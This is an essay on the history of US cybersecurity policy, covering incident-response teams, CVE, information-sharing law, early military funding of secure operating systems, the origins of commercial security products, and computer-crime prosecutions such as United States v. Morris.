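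The response teams soon found that they also had to coordinate with each other. In October 1989 a second worm, which displayed a protest against nuclear weapons, spread through a network that NASA and the Department of Energy used. The teams had trouble working together, and in 1990 they and others formed FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. FIRST is an association, not an agency, and its members come from governments, companies and universities. They use it to find out whom they can trust in other countries.

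*Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history based partly on interviews with seventeen early responders, shows that the system for responding to attacks grew without anyone designing it. Teams appeared in organisations and countries around the world, some with help from CERT. At first, responders relied on knowing each other. By the mid-1990s there were too many strangers for that, many of them working for private companies, so the older teams built training and accreditation schemes and common formats for exchanging data. Some of these worked worldwide, while others never spread beyond one region.

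Some national teams began outside government. Australia's first, AusCERT, started in 1993 at universities in Queensland and was later funded by its members' subscriptions. Most other countries relied more on public money. By the mid-2010s there were 316 response teams in 69 countries, according to Claims Journal.

### One name for each flaw

Different teams and products used to call the same flaw by different names, so an administrator could not easily tell whether two warnings were about the same flaw. In 1999 the non-profit MITRE started Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw its own number. Security companies worldwide depend on the list, and the US government pays MITRE to run it.

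In April 2025 CISA seemed about to let that contract expire, but after the security industry reacted with alarm, it extended the contract for a while, TechTarget reported. Meanwhile, members of the board that oversees the list had announced a CVE Foundation, meant to run the list without depending on one government. The episode supports both sides. A private replacement was proposed within a day or so, but CISA extended the contract before the replacement had to do anything. And in a quarter of a century, no company or group of companies had taken over the cost of a list that all of them used.

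The scare came in a period of wider cuts. About 1,000 people left CISA in the first half of 2025, out of roughly 3,200.

### Legal cover for companies that share

Companies often know about an attack before the government does, but they may be afraid to talk about it because admitting a security problem could lead to a lawsuit, and comparing notes with competitors could lead to an antitrust complaint. To reduce these risks, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. The law also exempts what they give the government from freedom-of-information requests, but it doesn't require them to share anything.

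The government's cyber information-sharing law expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that it lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. As of 5 December 2026, the law was due to expire on 11 December under a stopgap spending bill from September.

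Hardly anybody in Congress opposes renewing the cyber information-sharing law, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, is the obstacle. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes him saying he would support a long renewal if it came with an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration wants a simple ten-year extension, as do 35 business groups that wrote to Congress on 1 November. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill and the Senate did not.

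In *Cybersecurity* (2025), GAO found that the information-sharing law had helped information flow between the government and others. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, was more cautious. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He is better placed to know what existing members do than what firms that never joined do.

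There is also an objection to the legal protection itself, which Evan Swarztrauber, a policy consultant, raised on behalf of a sceptical consumer in an interview for *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (Tews, 2026). Companies have spent years selling insecure products and promising to patch them later, and if they can avoid lawsuits by reporting their flaws, they have less reason to prevent them. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the law protects the act of sharing and does not excuse every fault in the product. Still, the more a legal shield covers, the less the threat of a lawsuit will do to make software safer.

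### Would private coordination have appeared anyway?

Public bodies clearly did much of the coordination. To defend the strong version of the innovation-first view, someone would have to show that private parties would have done it if the government had not.

Some coordination would have appeared without the government, because private groups did organize some. In 1993 the mailing list Bugtraq began publicly posting full details of security flaws, partly because its users thought CERT and the vendors were too slow and secretive. By 1996 IBM was selling an emergency response service by subscription, with alerts tailored to each customer's systems. Antivirus research is an even better example. Viruses on personal computers mostly travelled on floppy disks and were not CERT's main concern, and in 1990 antivirus researchers formed an association, CARO, to work together on them and agree on their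 names.

The industry can also organise quickly today. Within a few months in 2026, IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard launched projects to coordinate the repair of flaws that AI had found. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, objected to Gold Eagle, telling Cybersecurity Dive, "There's no need for the government to step in here." In the same interview, though, he asked the government to hire staff again at CISA, which Congress had already given the job.

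These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all came after CERT and, apart from CARO, in some ways built on it or reacted against it. The projects of 2026 can use CVE numbers and decades of practice, none of which existed in 1988. The worm also weakens the case for private coordination, since vendors already had paying customers on the internet and none had set up a place to call for help. But most users in 1988 were academics who expected the network to be free, so there may have been too few customers for anybody to try.

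Paid services also leave non-subscribers without warnings, which is another example of the externality. IBM had good reason to warn its subscribers but none to warn a small college that had not paid, even though the college's infected computers could then attack IBM's customers. CERT sent its public advisories to everyone. In 2001 its parent institute joined an electronics trade association to create the Internet Security Alliance, whose members paid for early warnings, but CERT still depended on federal sponsors.

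Without CERT, private coordination would probably have come later and protected paying customers first, though nobody can say how much later. Existing records could settle part of the question. For flaws in the mid-1990s that CERT, Bugtraq and IBM all covered, someone could compare the dates of the warnings and count who could read each one. If the private warnings were as early and reached as many sites, CERT mattered less than its supporters think. It would also help to know how many founders of private teams had worked at CERT or learned from it, and Slayton and Clarke's interviews would be a good place to start.

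The gaps in the sharing law provide a more recent test of how much companies need the government. For six weeks in the autumn of 2025, companies had no legal protection for sharing new information. If they shared as much as before, they probably need the government less than they say. Daniel's impression suggests they did, but he speaks for one group. A count of what companies sent before, during and after the gap would be better evidence.

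## Who paid for the knowledge and the first products

When DARPA set up CERT at the end of 1988, the Defense Department had been funding computer security research for about twenty years. Most of that money went to research on how to stop people who shared a computer from reading secrets they had no right to see. Firewalls, antivirus software and the other products that companies sold in the 1990s mostly dealt with different problems, and much of the money behind them was private.

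### The Ware report

The government had helped to create the problem it was studying. ARPA (DARPA's name until 1972) paid for much of the early research on time-sharing, including work on Multics, an operating system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric developed together. Security was one of its design goals. ARPA gave the MIT laboratory about $2 million a year for eight years, according to *FAQ Multics History*, though the figure may include unrelated work there. The two companies put in comparable resources.

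In 1967 a large defence contractor proposed to sell outsiders time on an IBM computer that it also used for a classified aircraft project. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the Defense Department found it had no policy on this. The department asked ARPA to form a task force, and Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, chaired it. The members came from the NSA, the CIA, universities and companies, including IBM and Lockheed.

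Their report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report. It distinguishes closed environments from open ones. In a closed environment, every user has a security clearance, and the terminals and the lines to the computer are protected. In an open environment, some users have no clearance and work at unprotected terminals over unprotected lines. Ware's group thought that existing technology could make a closed system acceptably safe, but that it "cannot provide a secure system in an open environment". Commercial designers had not built security controls into their operating systems, so the group did not expect the average commercial product to have the features the military needed.

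This was a problem for parts of the armed forces. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to keep everything on one computer that people without clearances could use. Lipner points out that the Ware report in effect ruled out what such commands needed.

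Ware's group asked for more research and expected that the computing industry would eventually have to supply safeguards. But the Pentagon classified the group's report as confidential, so few people in the industry could read it. Although the report contained nothing that a well-stocked technical library lacked, the Pentagon was concerned that having officials on the task force might make it look like government policy.

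### The Anderson report and its $100 million

The Ware report described the problem thoroughly but said much less about solutions. In 1972 Roger Schell, an Air Force major who had worked on Multics as a doctoral student, commissioned a second panel to find solutions. It had ten members, including Lipner, and the consultant James Anderson wrote up its work.

The main idea in Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to read a file, change it, run another program or use a device, something has to check whether the person using the program has permission. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

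1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Schell's name for the software part of this mechanism was the security kernel.

Anderson used the conditions to show what was wrong with GCOS III, the operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was off whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf, which broke the second condition. If the operating system itself is counted as doing the checking, it broke the third condition, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A demonstration kernel that MITRE later built for the Air Force had about 1,000.

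The panel justified the research partly by the money it would save. Because the Air Force could not trust any computer to keep secrets apart, it ran separate machines for separate jobs, disconnected terminals during classified work and gave clearances to people who would otherwise not have needed them. Anderson put the avoidable cost at about $100 million a year.

The calculation is in a footnote. The Air Force spent about $342 million a year on data-processing staff and equipment, to which the panel added $5 million for physical security. The panel then attributed 40 per cent to the lack of secure systems. The arithmetic works only if the 40 per cent is added to what the computing would otherwise have cost. On that reading, $347 million is 1.4 times $248 million, and the difference is $99 million. Taking 40 per cent of the $347 million total would instead give $139 million.

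Even so, the $100 million is a rough guess from a document written to request money. Anderson thought the extra cost for a single system ranged from 10 per cent to more than 100 per cent, which would put the total at about $32 million to more than $170 million. He also seems to have applied the 40 per cent to the whole bill, whether or not a given computer held secrets.

Anderson's estimates of the cost of breaking in rested on more experience. A competent person could find and exploit a flaw in almost any commercial system with a month's work and less than $1,000 of computer time, or under $3,000 in total. Repairing every known flaw would raise the cost to only about $8,000, because new flaws would turn up. After one break-in test, the owner and the manufacturer of a large system spent 10 to 15 person-years on more than 250 changes. The panel thought such patching was futile for keeping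 secrets from a hostile user.

It proposed a research programme instead. MacKenzie and Pottinger give its cost as $8 million, but that covers only the main project, a prototype secure computer, over the fiscal years 1973 to 1978. Anderson's full plan, which also included secure terminals and encryption equipment, interim repairs and longer-term research, came to about $29.6 million.

### Breaking into the products on sale

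The Air Force also paid people to attack commercial computers. *Computer Security: The Achilles' Heel of the Electronic Air Force?* (Schell, 1979) describes tests in which Schell took part. The testers worked as ordinary users with limited access, and every time they found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

An IBM computer that held confidential information about Air Force contracts printed everyone's passwords when the testers asked for the password file by name. The Pentagon's GCOS operating system left a copy of the passwords in memory, where anybody could print it. An intelligence organisation put a lot of effort into fixing its own copy of GCOS, but the testers still got in. From there they could reach classified information on other computers in the network.

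Multics had the best security design of any system Schell tested, but it had holes. A user could change a request after Multics had checked that it was allowed but before Multics carried it out. The testers used their access to plant a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, in the master copy of the software at Honeywell, which had bought General Electric's computer business. The trap door took up fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000. Honeywell could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and shipped it to every Multics customer. When Honeywell produced a new version that corrected the reported flaws, the testers broke in through a flaw the corrections had created.

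Schell had an interest in the matter, because he had thought of the security kernel and was protesting that the Pentagon had stopped work on it. But the products were on sale, some with advertising that stressed their security, and the companies selling them had not found the weaknesses first.

### Why Project Guardian ended

By then the government had abandoned one secure operating system. ADEPT-50, which the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s with ARPA's money, ran on a standard IBM 360. It gave each file a security label, and anything a job produced got the label of the most sensitive material the job had used so far. Weissman explains in *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* that the designers kept the security controls in a separate part of the system so that people could examine them closely. This was close to the idea of a kernel. But in 1969 reviewers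 for the Air Force judged the system's risks and limitations too great, and defence projects that had planned to use ADEPT-50 dropped it.

The Air Force did better with Multics. The Pentagon's data centre wanted programmers with Secret clearances to share a computer with analysts who handled Top Secret data. Honeywell added the necessary controls, based on mathematical models of security that the Air Force had paid for. Schell recalled that Honeywell's engineers had predicted the controls would make every job take four times as long. He said the company agreed to pay half the cost only after the testers read a password that had just been changed, in front of one of its vice-presidents. ARPA paid the other half. The finished version of Multics ran slightly faster than the old one.

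Schell also remembered that General Motors and Ford wanted something similar to protect their engineering data, but that Honeywell's engineers still saw no point in it. So here the government did push a company into making something that commercial customers wanted. It may not have had to push very hard. On Multicians, the website of people who worked on the system, one of them recalls that the Air Force's project was a natural extension of Multics and "came with money we needed".

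Project Guardian was more ambitious and would have rebuilt Multics around a security kernel. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) names Honeywell, the Air Force and ARPA as sponsors of the MIT part of the work. Honeywell was also to build a small secure computer, SCOMP, to handle communications between Multics and its users' terminals.

The funding collapsed in 1976, when the new Multics was still at an early stage of design. Lipner, who had worked on the project at MITRE, attributes this largely to senior people in the Air Force who believed industry would solve any problem worth solving and never fully backed the budget. Schell blamed the Pentagon's research office, which he said cut his budget every year and eventually argued that a secure Multics would be useless even if it worked, because sharing computers among many users was wasteful.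 The two accounts are compatible, but both men wanted the project to continue.

The Air Force executives made the innovation-first argument almost fifty years before Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint, and industry did respond, up to a point. IBM announced in 1972 that it would spend $40 million on security over five years, as Anderson noted in the second volume of the report. Schell estimated that total spending on his own programme from 1971 to 1976 was roughly $9 million. By the end of the 1970s companies could buy programs that controlled who could open which files on an IBM mainframe. IBM sold RACF, and a small firm that Barry Schrager helped to found produced a rival, ACF2. Schrager had spent ten years at the University of Illinois, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Barry Schrager* (2012).

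These products met a real need by keeping employees out of each other's files, but the Air Force needed stronger protection. Anderson's panel wanted a system that would withstand a hostile programmer, and the mainframe programs depended on an operating system that a good programmer could get around. Anderson had explained that companies built them this way because designers thought it unrealistic that a commercial user would deliberately attack the machine, and most of their customers were commercial.

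### Research that led nowhere

ARPA and the NSA kept the research going after 1976. By the late 1970s ARPA was paying for all or part of at least four secure operating systems. Lipner objects that government contractors were building them, not the companies that sold computers. He is also surprised that Anderson's report doesn't discuss a computer industry with customers other than the government. Anderson's panel assumed the government would write a specification and suppliers would build to it.

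Several of the projects stalled. SRI International, a research institute in California, began the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973 with money from the NSA, planning to prove mathematically that the system did what its designers intended. The specification alone filled 400 pages, and in 1980 the team suggested that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system". Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to prove a kernel for Unix correct but stopped after 35 to 40 per cent of it. Autodin II, a secure network for the Defense Department, fell two and a half years behind schedule, partly because its contract never properly defined "kernel", and the department cancelled it in 1982.

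Some of this work did reach the market, but it took about twenty years. Earl Boebert worked on PSOS at Honeywell and later helped to form Secure Computing Corporation, which sold a firewall called Sidewinder. He discusses all three in the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with W. Earl Boebert*. Between PSOS and Sidewinder, Honeywell developed a secure computer called LOCK with NSA funding. Sidewinder used a method from LOCK for confining each program to the files it needs. Sidewinder's customers mainly wanted to keep strangers out of their networks, which was not the problem PSOS was designed to solve.

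The government did get something lasting from the kernel research. The Orange Book turned Anderson's conditions into grades for commercial products.

### From funder to seller

The products that ordinary internet users came to rely on had more varied origins. The table lists eight of them and who paid for the important early work. It covers the United States except where it names another country.

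| Technology | Who paid | Who built it | Who sold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Digital Equipment Corporation; then DARPA | Digital; Trusted Information Systems | Digital; Trusted Information Systems; Check Point (Israel) |
| Intrusion detection | The Navy, the Air Force and the Department of Energy | SRI International; University of California, Davis | Haystack Labs; WheelGroup, later part of Cisco |
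| Public-key cryptography | National Science Foundation; Office of Naval Research; in secret, the British government | Stanford; MIT; GCHQ (Britain) | RSA Data Security |
| Kerberos | Digital and IBM | MIT | CyberSafe; Microsoft, as part of Windows |
| SSL | Netscape | Netscape | Netscape, then other makers of browsers and web servers |
| Antivirus software | Private developers | Small firms and hobbyists in several countries | McAfee, Symantec and others |
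| Buffer-overflow defences | DARPA; also volunteers and IBM | Oregon Graduate Institute; independent programmers | WireX; Microsoft, with its own version |
| Vulnerability scanning | Mostly the authors themselves | Students and independent programmers | Internet Security Systems |

**Firewalls.** A firewall controls what passes between an organisation's network and the internet. Trusted Information Systems wrote its widely used Firewall Toolkit under a DARPA contract and gave away the source code in 1993. It later sold a commercial firewall, Gauntlet, based on the toolkit. Steve Walker, the company's founder, had earlier run computer security research at ARPA. *Oral history interview with Terry Benzel* (Benzel, 2014) covers the firewall work of the company, where Benzel was a vice-president. Benzel had once helped the government evaluate SCOMP, so the company could draw on people as well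 as money from the defence programme.

However, DARPA did not pay for the first firewall. Digital was already selling one, which Marcus Ranum, the toolkit's main author, had worked on. The DARPA contract made a privately developed idea cheap and easy to copy. Check Point released its own firewall in 1994 without DARPA's help.

**Intrusion detection.** An intrusion detector looks for signs that someone has broken in or is misusing an account. UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I* includes another report by Anderson, from 1980, on monitoring a computer's records for threats. The Navy then paid SRI to develop a system that learned each user's normal behaviour and flagged departures from it. WheelGroup's founders had worked on the Air Force's own network defence. This is the clearest case in the table of public money coming first and companies following.

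**Public-key cryptography.** Older codes use the same key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the two parties have to share a secret beforehand. In a public-key system, anyone can scramble a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key will unscramble it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976 and acknowledged a grant from the National Science Foundation in their paper. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime numbers that divide a very large number. They had funding from the foundation and from the Navy's research office.

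Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked out much the same public-key methods between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept them secret until 1997, so this publicly funded work did not help the market.

Kerberos lets a user prove who they are to other computers without sending a password across the network. It came out of Project Athena, a campus computing project at MIT that Digital and IBM paid for. GAO found that by 1989 the Berkeley Unix group and Sun were considering it for their own systems.

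**SSL.** SSL encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Netscape developed it in the mid-1990s so that people would feel safe typing in credit card numbers. Researchers at the University of Texas had used an NSA grant to build a system with a similar purpose in 1993, but people were using Netscape's browser.

The government had little to do with **antivirus software**. In 1989 GAO found that DARPA, NIST and the National Computer Security Center were sponsoring a good deal of security research, but none aimed specifically at viruses. The centre was testing commercial antivirus programs instead. GAO named three products already on the market, called Disk Watcher, Protec and Condom.

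**Buffer-overflow defences.** The second volume of Anderson's report described a buffer-overflow attack in 1972, sixteen years before the Morris worm used one against fingerd. A general defence came a decade after the worm. StackGuard, which DARPA funded, made programs put a known value next to the address that an attacker would need to overwrite, and check that the value had not changed before using the address. A little earlier, volunteers had patched Linux so that it would refuse to run instructions from the part of memory that held these addresses. Microsoft added a check like StackGuard's to its programming tools in 2002.

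A vulnerability scanner checks computers for known weaknesses. Dan Farmer wrote an early one, COPS, as a student at Purdue, where Spafford supervised the work. Christopher Klaus wrote another as a student in Georgia and founded Internet Security Systems to sell it. No federal programme supported either project, although both men attended public universities.

### What might have come anyway

Four of these eight technologies (Kerberos, SSL, antivirus software and vulnerability scanning) were essentially private from the start. Firewalls had already appeared without DARPA, and buffer-overflow defences probably would have too, though perhaps not as soon. No company seems to have been the first to develop public-key cryptography or intrusion detection.

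Public-key cryptography is the more interesting of the two because several people found it independently within a few years, so it probably would not have stayed undiscovered for long. Besides the Stanford and GCHQ groups, Ralph Merkle came up with a version of it as a student at Berkeley. But all of them were at universities or worked for a government. IBM's excellent cryptographers, who designed the cipher that the US government adopted as its standard in the 1970s, are not known to have found it.

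The table also leaves out what people had learned on earlier grants and contracts. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder were among the leaders of the Multics kernel project. Saltzer later became technical director of Project Athena and helped design Kerberos. Schroeder went to Xerox, where he and Roger Needham published the method on which Kerberos is based. Digital and IBM paid for Kerberos, but ARPA and the Air Force had paid for much of what its designers knew. SSL similarly relied on RSA. Anyone who claims that private firms would have managed alone has to explain where they would have found the people and the mathematics.

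However, several internet users told GAO that the federal government, and the Defense Department in particular, had always cared more about restricting access to data than protecting it from unauthorised change. The systems that met its strictest requirements did so through physical isolation, which often made them unacceptably slow, limited and expensive for an open network.

Nobody seems to have compiled a full account of federal spending, since the money came from so many budgets. Schell recalled drawing on so many that GAO's auditors couldn't trace where all his money had come from. Civilian funding became much easier to see after the attacks of September 2001. The Cyber Security Research and Development Act of 2002 authorised about $900 million over five years for research and training through the National Science Foundation and NIST, although Congress still had to vote the money each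 year. In 2005 a committee advising the President found that the foundation's main programme in the field could fund only 8 per cent of the proposals it received, and asked for another $90 million a year.

The historical record is enough to reject the strong version of the innovation-first view about the underlying knowledge. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that companies can produce useful security products without being required to. Honeywell added its controls to Multics because someone else was paying half the cost, not because a rule required it.

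## What prosecution did

Criminal law was the strongest power that American governments used after the Morris worm. CERT could only give advice and DARPA could only provide money, but a federal prosecutor could ask a judge to send someone to prison. Governments used this power against the man who wrote the worm, not against the firms that had shipped the faulty software.

### The law in 1988

Congress passed the first federal computer crime law in 1984, after newspapers and the film *WarGames* had made young hackers look like a national threat. *Cybercrime Litigation*, Mayer's 2016 study of federal court filings, names Phillip Fadriquela as the first person indicted under the law. Fadriquela, who worked in data processing during the day, broke into government computers at night and told the press he "was just playing."

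In 1986 Congress rewrote the law and renamed it the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To win a conviction for the felony they later charged Morris with, prosecutors had to prove four things:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer".
2. The defendant had no authorization to do so.
3. The access altered or damaged information, or kept legitimate users from using the computer or its information.
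4. Other people lost at least $1,000 in total within a year.

Federal interest computers included many that the government or a financial institution used, and any computer in a crime that involved machines in more than one state. On a national network, the second category could cover almost any machine an attacker reached.

In 1989 GAO still doubted that the Act covered every worm or virus, because Congress had not defined "access" or "prevents the authorized use". Electronic mail was open to everybody, so sending a program by mail might not count as unauthorized access, and merely slowing a computer down might not count as preventing its use. The older fraud laws fit even worse, since someone who writes a worm usually isn't trying to obtain anything of value. GAO also worried that prosecutors, judges and juries would struggle with the technical evidence.

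The states had a little more experience. In October 1988, shortly before the worm, a Texas court sentenced Donald Burleson to seven years' probation for planting a virus in the computers of a company that had fired him. He also had to pay the company $11,800, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First Person Convicted of Planting Computer ‘Virus’ Must Pay $11,800*. The prosecutor had worked on the case for about three years. The defence asked for the company's backup tapes, which held confidential records, and got to examine them for one weekend while the company kept possession of them. GAO thought such demands could discourage victims from going to court.

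### United States v. Morris

A federal grand jury in Syracuse, New York, indicted Morris in July 1989, more than eight months after the worm. Markoff (1989), in *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network*, reported that the Justice Department had been divided over whether it could prove the charge. Lawyers familiar with the case thought the government would have to show that Morris meant to cripple the network, but his friends said he had meant the program to stay hidden. The local US attorney had considered letting him plead guilty to a misdemeanour, but officials in Washington wanted to make an example of the case. The prosecution was also awkward for the government because Morris's father was a chief scientist at the NSA.

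Morris testified that the worm was an experiment and that he had made a programming error. The jury convicted him in January 1990. He appealed, and in *United States v. Morris* (1991) the Second Circuit settled the question that had worried the Justice Department.

The dispute was over whether the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. Morris argued that it did, and that the government therefore had to prove he meant to stop people using their computers. He had decent evidence for this reading. A Senate committee had described the new offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House committee had called it "malicious damage". The government relied partly on a comma in the statute that separated the access from the damage.

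The judges found the comma inconclusive, so they compared the 1986 wording with the 1984 wording it replaced. The old version used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only for the access. The committee reports also showed that Congress was worried about people who stumbled into somebody else's files, and requiring intentional access was enough to protect them. So someone who broke in deliberately was guilty even if the damage was an accident. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in 1996, in a case that the law professor Orin Kerr cites.

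Morris also denied that his access was unauthorized. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and he was allowed to send mail to other computers on the network and look up their users. At most, he said, he had exceeded his authorized access, which this part of the Act did not punish. The court replied that he had used holes in sendmail and fingerd to get into other computers, rather than using the programs to send mail or look up users, and that his worm had guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. His legitimate access to some computers did not protect him either, since the Senate committee had expected the law to apply to a Labor Department employee who used the department's computers to break into the FBI's.

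This answered GAO's question about programs that arrive by mail, at least when they exploit a flaw to get in. Many of the machines had crashed or stopped responding, so the court did not have to decide whether merely slowing a computer was enough. It also didn't have to settle the dispute over the worm's total cost, because the threshold was only $1,000 and some individual sites had spent more than $53,000.

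Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990). The judge gave Morris three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the cost of supervising him.

Morris was apparently not the first person convicted under the 1986 Act, though he is often described that way. The hacker magazine Phrack (1989) carried a report that Herbert Zinn, an 18-year-old from Chicago, had received nine months in prison under the Act in February 1989, before Morris was indicted. Zinn had broken into military and AT&T computers and copied 55 programs. Morris was the first person convicted of the offence that covers preventing other people from using a computer.

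### Spies, thieves and a games company

An earlier investigation shows how much work it could take to find an intruder. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who was managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts and found that somebody was using the laboratory's machines to reach military ones. He watched for months, and eventually planted fake files about missile defence to keep the intruder connected long enough to trace the call. The trace led to Markus Hess in Hanover, who belonged to a group that sold material to the KGB. In 1990 a West German court convicted three members of the group of espionage and gave them suspended sentences. Stoll writes in *The Cuckoo's Egg* that the FBI took little interest at first because the loss was so small.

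Kevin Mitnick fared worse than Morris. He had illegally obtained a program from Digital Equipment, broken into the University of Southern California's computer system, and possessed 16 unauthorized long-distance telephone numbers. In July 1989 he was sentenced to a year in prison, which Compute!'s *Courts Get Tough on Hackers* (1989) called the stiffest sentence for hacking so far. A friend who had let Mitnick use a computer at his workplace got five years' probation. After prison, Mitnick went back to hacking, became a fugitive and was arrested again in 1995.

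The Secret Service, which also investigated computer fraud, went too far in 1990. On 1 March its agents searched Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas, because they suspected an employee of involvement with a stolen telephone company document. They took the draft of a rulebook and several computers, including one that held customers' unread email. Prosecutors never charged the company. In 1993 a federal judge ordered the Secret Service to pay about $50,000 in damages, plus legal costs.

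The document concerned the 911 emergency telephone system. Craig Neidorf, a student, published an edited version of it in Phrack, and prosecutors in Chicago charged him with wire fraud and computer fraud. The telephone company had valued the document at more than $79,000. In July 1990 the defence showed that the public could buy much the same information for about $13, and the government dropped the case.

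People often confuse the Austin search with Operation Sundevil, a separate crackdown that May. In Sundevil, about 150 agents carried out 27 search warrants in a dozen or so cities and made three arrests.

These cases partly confirm GAO's fear that the technical side would be a problem, though not in the way it expected. Morris's jury coped with the evidence well enough, but the agents and prosecutors of 1990 could not reliably tell whether a secret was valuable or separate a suspect's computer from his employer's business.

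### Did it deter anyone?

Prosecution could have made computers safer by jailing attackers or deterring others, but there is no good way to check whether it did in the years after Morris. For decades, the main FBI crime statistics covered reported offences for a few major crimes, such as murder and burglary, and only arrests for several other kinds of crime, according to the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). Hacking was not one of the major crimes, so there is no long series that could show whether it fell after 1990.

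The best-known estimate of an attacker's chance of arrest comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper from Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues found no consistent national count of prosecutions, so they used arrests. The FBI reported 105 arrests for computer intrusion in 2014 and 49 in 2015. For 2016, state and local police reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. If the FBI made about as many arrests in 2016 as in the previous two years, the total was around 900.

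The FBI's internet crime centre received 298,728 complaints that year, which makes the arrest rate 0.3 per cent. If only about one victim in six reports a crime, the real rate may be nearer 0.05 per cent. By comparison, police cleared about 18 per cent of property crimes and 46 per cent of violent ones.

This comparison makes the police look worse than they were. Most of the arrests were for hacking, but the complaints covered every kind of internet crime, including ordinary fraud. Counting only the roughly 50,000 complaints about identity theft, data breaches, ransomware and other malicious software raises the rate to nearly 2 per cent. Arrest figures also count people, while clearance rates count crimes, so someone arrested for breaking into a thousand accounts appears only once. Even so, 2 per cent is about a ninth of the rate for property crime, and it leaves out crimes that victims did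 not report.

Convictions are fewer still. Eoyang and colleagues found that referrals from the internet crime centre led to nineteen convictions in 2015 and nine in 2016, though the FBI also had cases from elsewhere. Convictions are rare partly because victims often lack the records investigators need, according to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* (2026). Attackers may also live in countries that won't hand them over.

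Mayer found that the typical criminal case under the Act had little to do with breaking in. The most common involved a low-level government employee who had misused data. Civil cases were mostly disputes between businesses or between companies and their former staff. He saw little reason to believe that the law deterred the most dangerous hackers. Mayer had taken part in two well-known cases under the Act, so he was not neutral in the debate, but he based his description of who ends up in court on hundreds of filings.

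Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang did find some evidence of deterrence when they studied denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding, in 106 countries between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the Convention on Cybercrime reduced the attacks by at least 11.8 per cent. The effect disappeared in countries that had opted out of provisions on international cooperation, and the researchers found signs that some attacks moved elsewhere. This is a modest effect on one kind of attack, but it suggests that at least some attackers weigh the risk of prosecution.

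The law probably deters some amateurs and people who live within reach of the police. A conviction for something similar in 1987 might have deterred Morris himself. A foreign gang or intelligence service has much less to fear.

### The risk for people who look for flaws

Some computer experts thought in 1989 that Morris had done the country a service by exposing poor security. The court accepted that this was his goal, but it was no defence. His appeal therefore mattered to anyone who wanted to test a system without the owner's permission, because a tester also gets in on purpose and hopes to do no harm. The damage alleged in Morris's indictment included the expense of diagnosing the worm, and a worried company can easily spend $1,000 finding out what a tester did. In 1996 Congress made unintended damage a lesser crime unless the intruder had been reckless, but it did not exempt security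 research.

The best-known prosecution of someone who found a flaw was that of Andrew Auernheimer, described in *CFAA Cases*, a list kept by NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers. Auernheimer found that AT&T's website would give out the email addresses of iPad customers, collected them and passed them to a news site. He was sentenced to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so it did not decide whether he had broken the Act. A careful researcher would not have passed the addresses to a news site, but even careful researchers could not be sure what the Act allowed.

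They had another reason to worry, because the Act also punishes people who "exceed authorized access" and courts disagreed about what that meant. Four federal appeals courts thought it could include using a computer for a forbidden purpose, while three applied it only to information the user was not allowed to reach at all. Under the broader reading, breaking a website's terms of service might be a federal crime. Researchers often have to break such terms, for example by opening a test account under a false name.

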